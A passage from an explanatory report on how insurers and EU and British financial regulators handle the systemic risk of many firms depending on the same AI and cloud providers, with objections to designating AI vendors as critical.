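According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which they call silent coverage. Merck's property policies created a similar problem, because the insurers had covered computer damage without pricing the risk of an attack on thousands of companies at once.

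Insurers have begun to remove some of this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, prepared optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. These clauses mainly concern people harmed by a company's use of AI, such as someone defamed by a chatbot. They do not settle whether a cyber policy pays when an AI model the company uses is unavailable.

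Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from the failure of an AI provider that many policyholders depend on. That would protect the insurers but leave customers without cover for failures they cannot easily absorb collectively. In the meantime, Trout and colleagues want insurers to record which models their policyholders use, build scenarios of large failures, and write clearer policies. They think policies that explicitly cover AI could have limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

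That forecast is optimistic. Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but Trout and colleagues expect AI to change too fast for that method. They propose testing each system, much as cyber insurers can use simulated break-ins. Such tests may show which customer's agent is more likely to make a mistake, but they show little about how often a provider will fail for all its customers. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest government support or bonds whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Their lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and would benefit if the market grew.

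Insurers could improve customers' incentives even before they can cover the worst failures. An insurer that knows which policyholders have working backups could charge them less, and the savings would help pay for the backups.

### How the EU and Britain supervise critical vendors

Financial regulators have gone further than most in supervising shared vendors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and of the subcontractors behind important services.

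EU authorities use the registers to find vendors whose failure could disrupt the financial system. They consider how many firms use a vendor, how important those firms are, whether the firms depend on it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. They then designate the critical vendors and appoint one authority to lead the supervision of each.

The lead authority can demand documents, inspect the vendor and recommend changes. A vendor that withholds information can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A vendor may reject a recommendation, but the authorities can publish its refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using the vendor. That threat is weak if many firms cannot replace the vendor quickly, and being hard to replace is one of the reasons a vendor is designated.

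The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software companies Oracle and SAP, and the data centre company Equinix. OpenAI, Anthropic and CrowdStrike were not on it. So if a bank used Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors could ask Amazon how it would restore its servers, but they had no such power over Anthropic's decision to change or withdraw a model.

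Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury may designate a vendor if a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators then supervise the vendor's services to financial firms. Their rules require designated vendors to map what those services depend on, test the services against severe disruptions and report serious incidents.

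A committee of British MPs complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as something commentators expected.

Financial firms have duties even if their vendor is not designated. British rules require them to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby notes that firms usually measure disruption by how long a service is down. A bank's credit model could misjudge applicants for a month without breaching a four-hour limit on downtime, because it would still answer every request. Shelby proposes that firms also decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. Such a limit would suit faults like the ones in Claude's serving software in 2025, which designation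 alone would not reveal.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap. Shelby explains that it mainly covers whether an AI system is safe, fair and well documented, while DORA covers whether a service keeps running when something fails. A bank could comply with the AI Act and still have no plan for losing its only model.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified dependence on a few suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, listed supplier concentration and the similarity of models among the features of AI that could amplify a crisis. They recommended competition policy as well as changes to financial regulation, since supervising existing providers does not create new ones.

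### Rules outside finance

EU law outside finance emphasises security more than dependence on single vendors. The NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage risks from their suppliers and report serious incidents. It also covers cloud companies and data centres. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most software products to meet security standards from December 2027. Neither law makes a single authority responsible for identifying an AI model that hospitals, airlines and power companies all depend on.

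The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software and AI systems as products. People can claim for injuries, damaged property or destroyed personal data, including when a faulty update caused the harm. A company in Delta's position could not use it to recover lost revenue.

A 1962 law lets US federal banking regulators examine companies that provide certain services to banks. The country has no general counterpart to DORA's system for identifying and designating critical technology vendors, either for finance or across all industries. US customers therefore depend more on contracts, lawsuits and insurance, which left much of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage with the affected organisations.

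### Objections to designating AI providers

Financial supervisors see only part of the risk. DORA's registers would not identify an AI provider that is vital to hospitals but does little critical work for banks. M.E.Doc would not have qualified for designation either, since it had few direct users in EU finance. Designation can still help people outside finance when a vendor runs the same systems for all its customers. If Amazon makes its cloud more reliable for banks, hospitals that use it should also benefit.

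By comparing banks' emergency plans, supervisors can also find out before an outage whether too many banks rely on the same backup provider, which no single customer can see.

Designation could also help large providers stay large. They can afford the inspections more easily than smaller companies can, and customers may take official supervision as a sign of quality. DORA lets vendors ask to be designated, which suggests that some may see an advantage in it. Britain tries to limit this advantage by barring vendors from implying that designation means official approval. Since regulators designate only companies that are already hard to replace, the rules need not burden small newcomers. Making it easier for customers to switch providers would do more to weaken the large providers' advantage.

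Forcing companies to use different models could do a lot of harm. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers did best with the newest and most accurate models, even though those models made similar mistakes. A regulator that pushed a hospital towards a weaker model for the sake of variety might cause daily errors to prevent an outage that happens once in several years.

DORA and the British regime do not require this. They ask firms to plan for the loss of a vendor. A hospital following the same approach could use the best model on ordinary days and keep another ready. Nagaraj and Lee argue for going further and limiting shared dependence before a failure, because monitoring cannot remove the risk that remains when everyone uses one model. Their argument is strongest for irreversible actions, such as an agent sending large payments to the wrong accounts. For work that staff can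 check and correct the next day, requiring a tested fallback costs less and lets customers use the better model.
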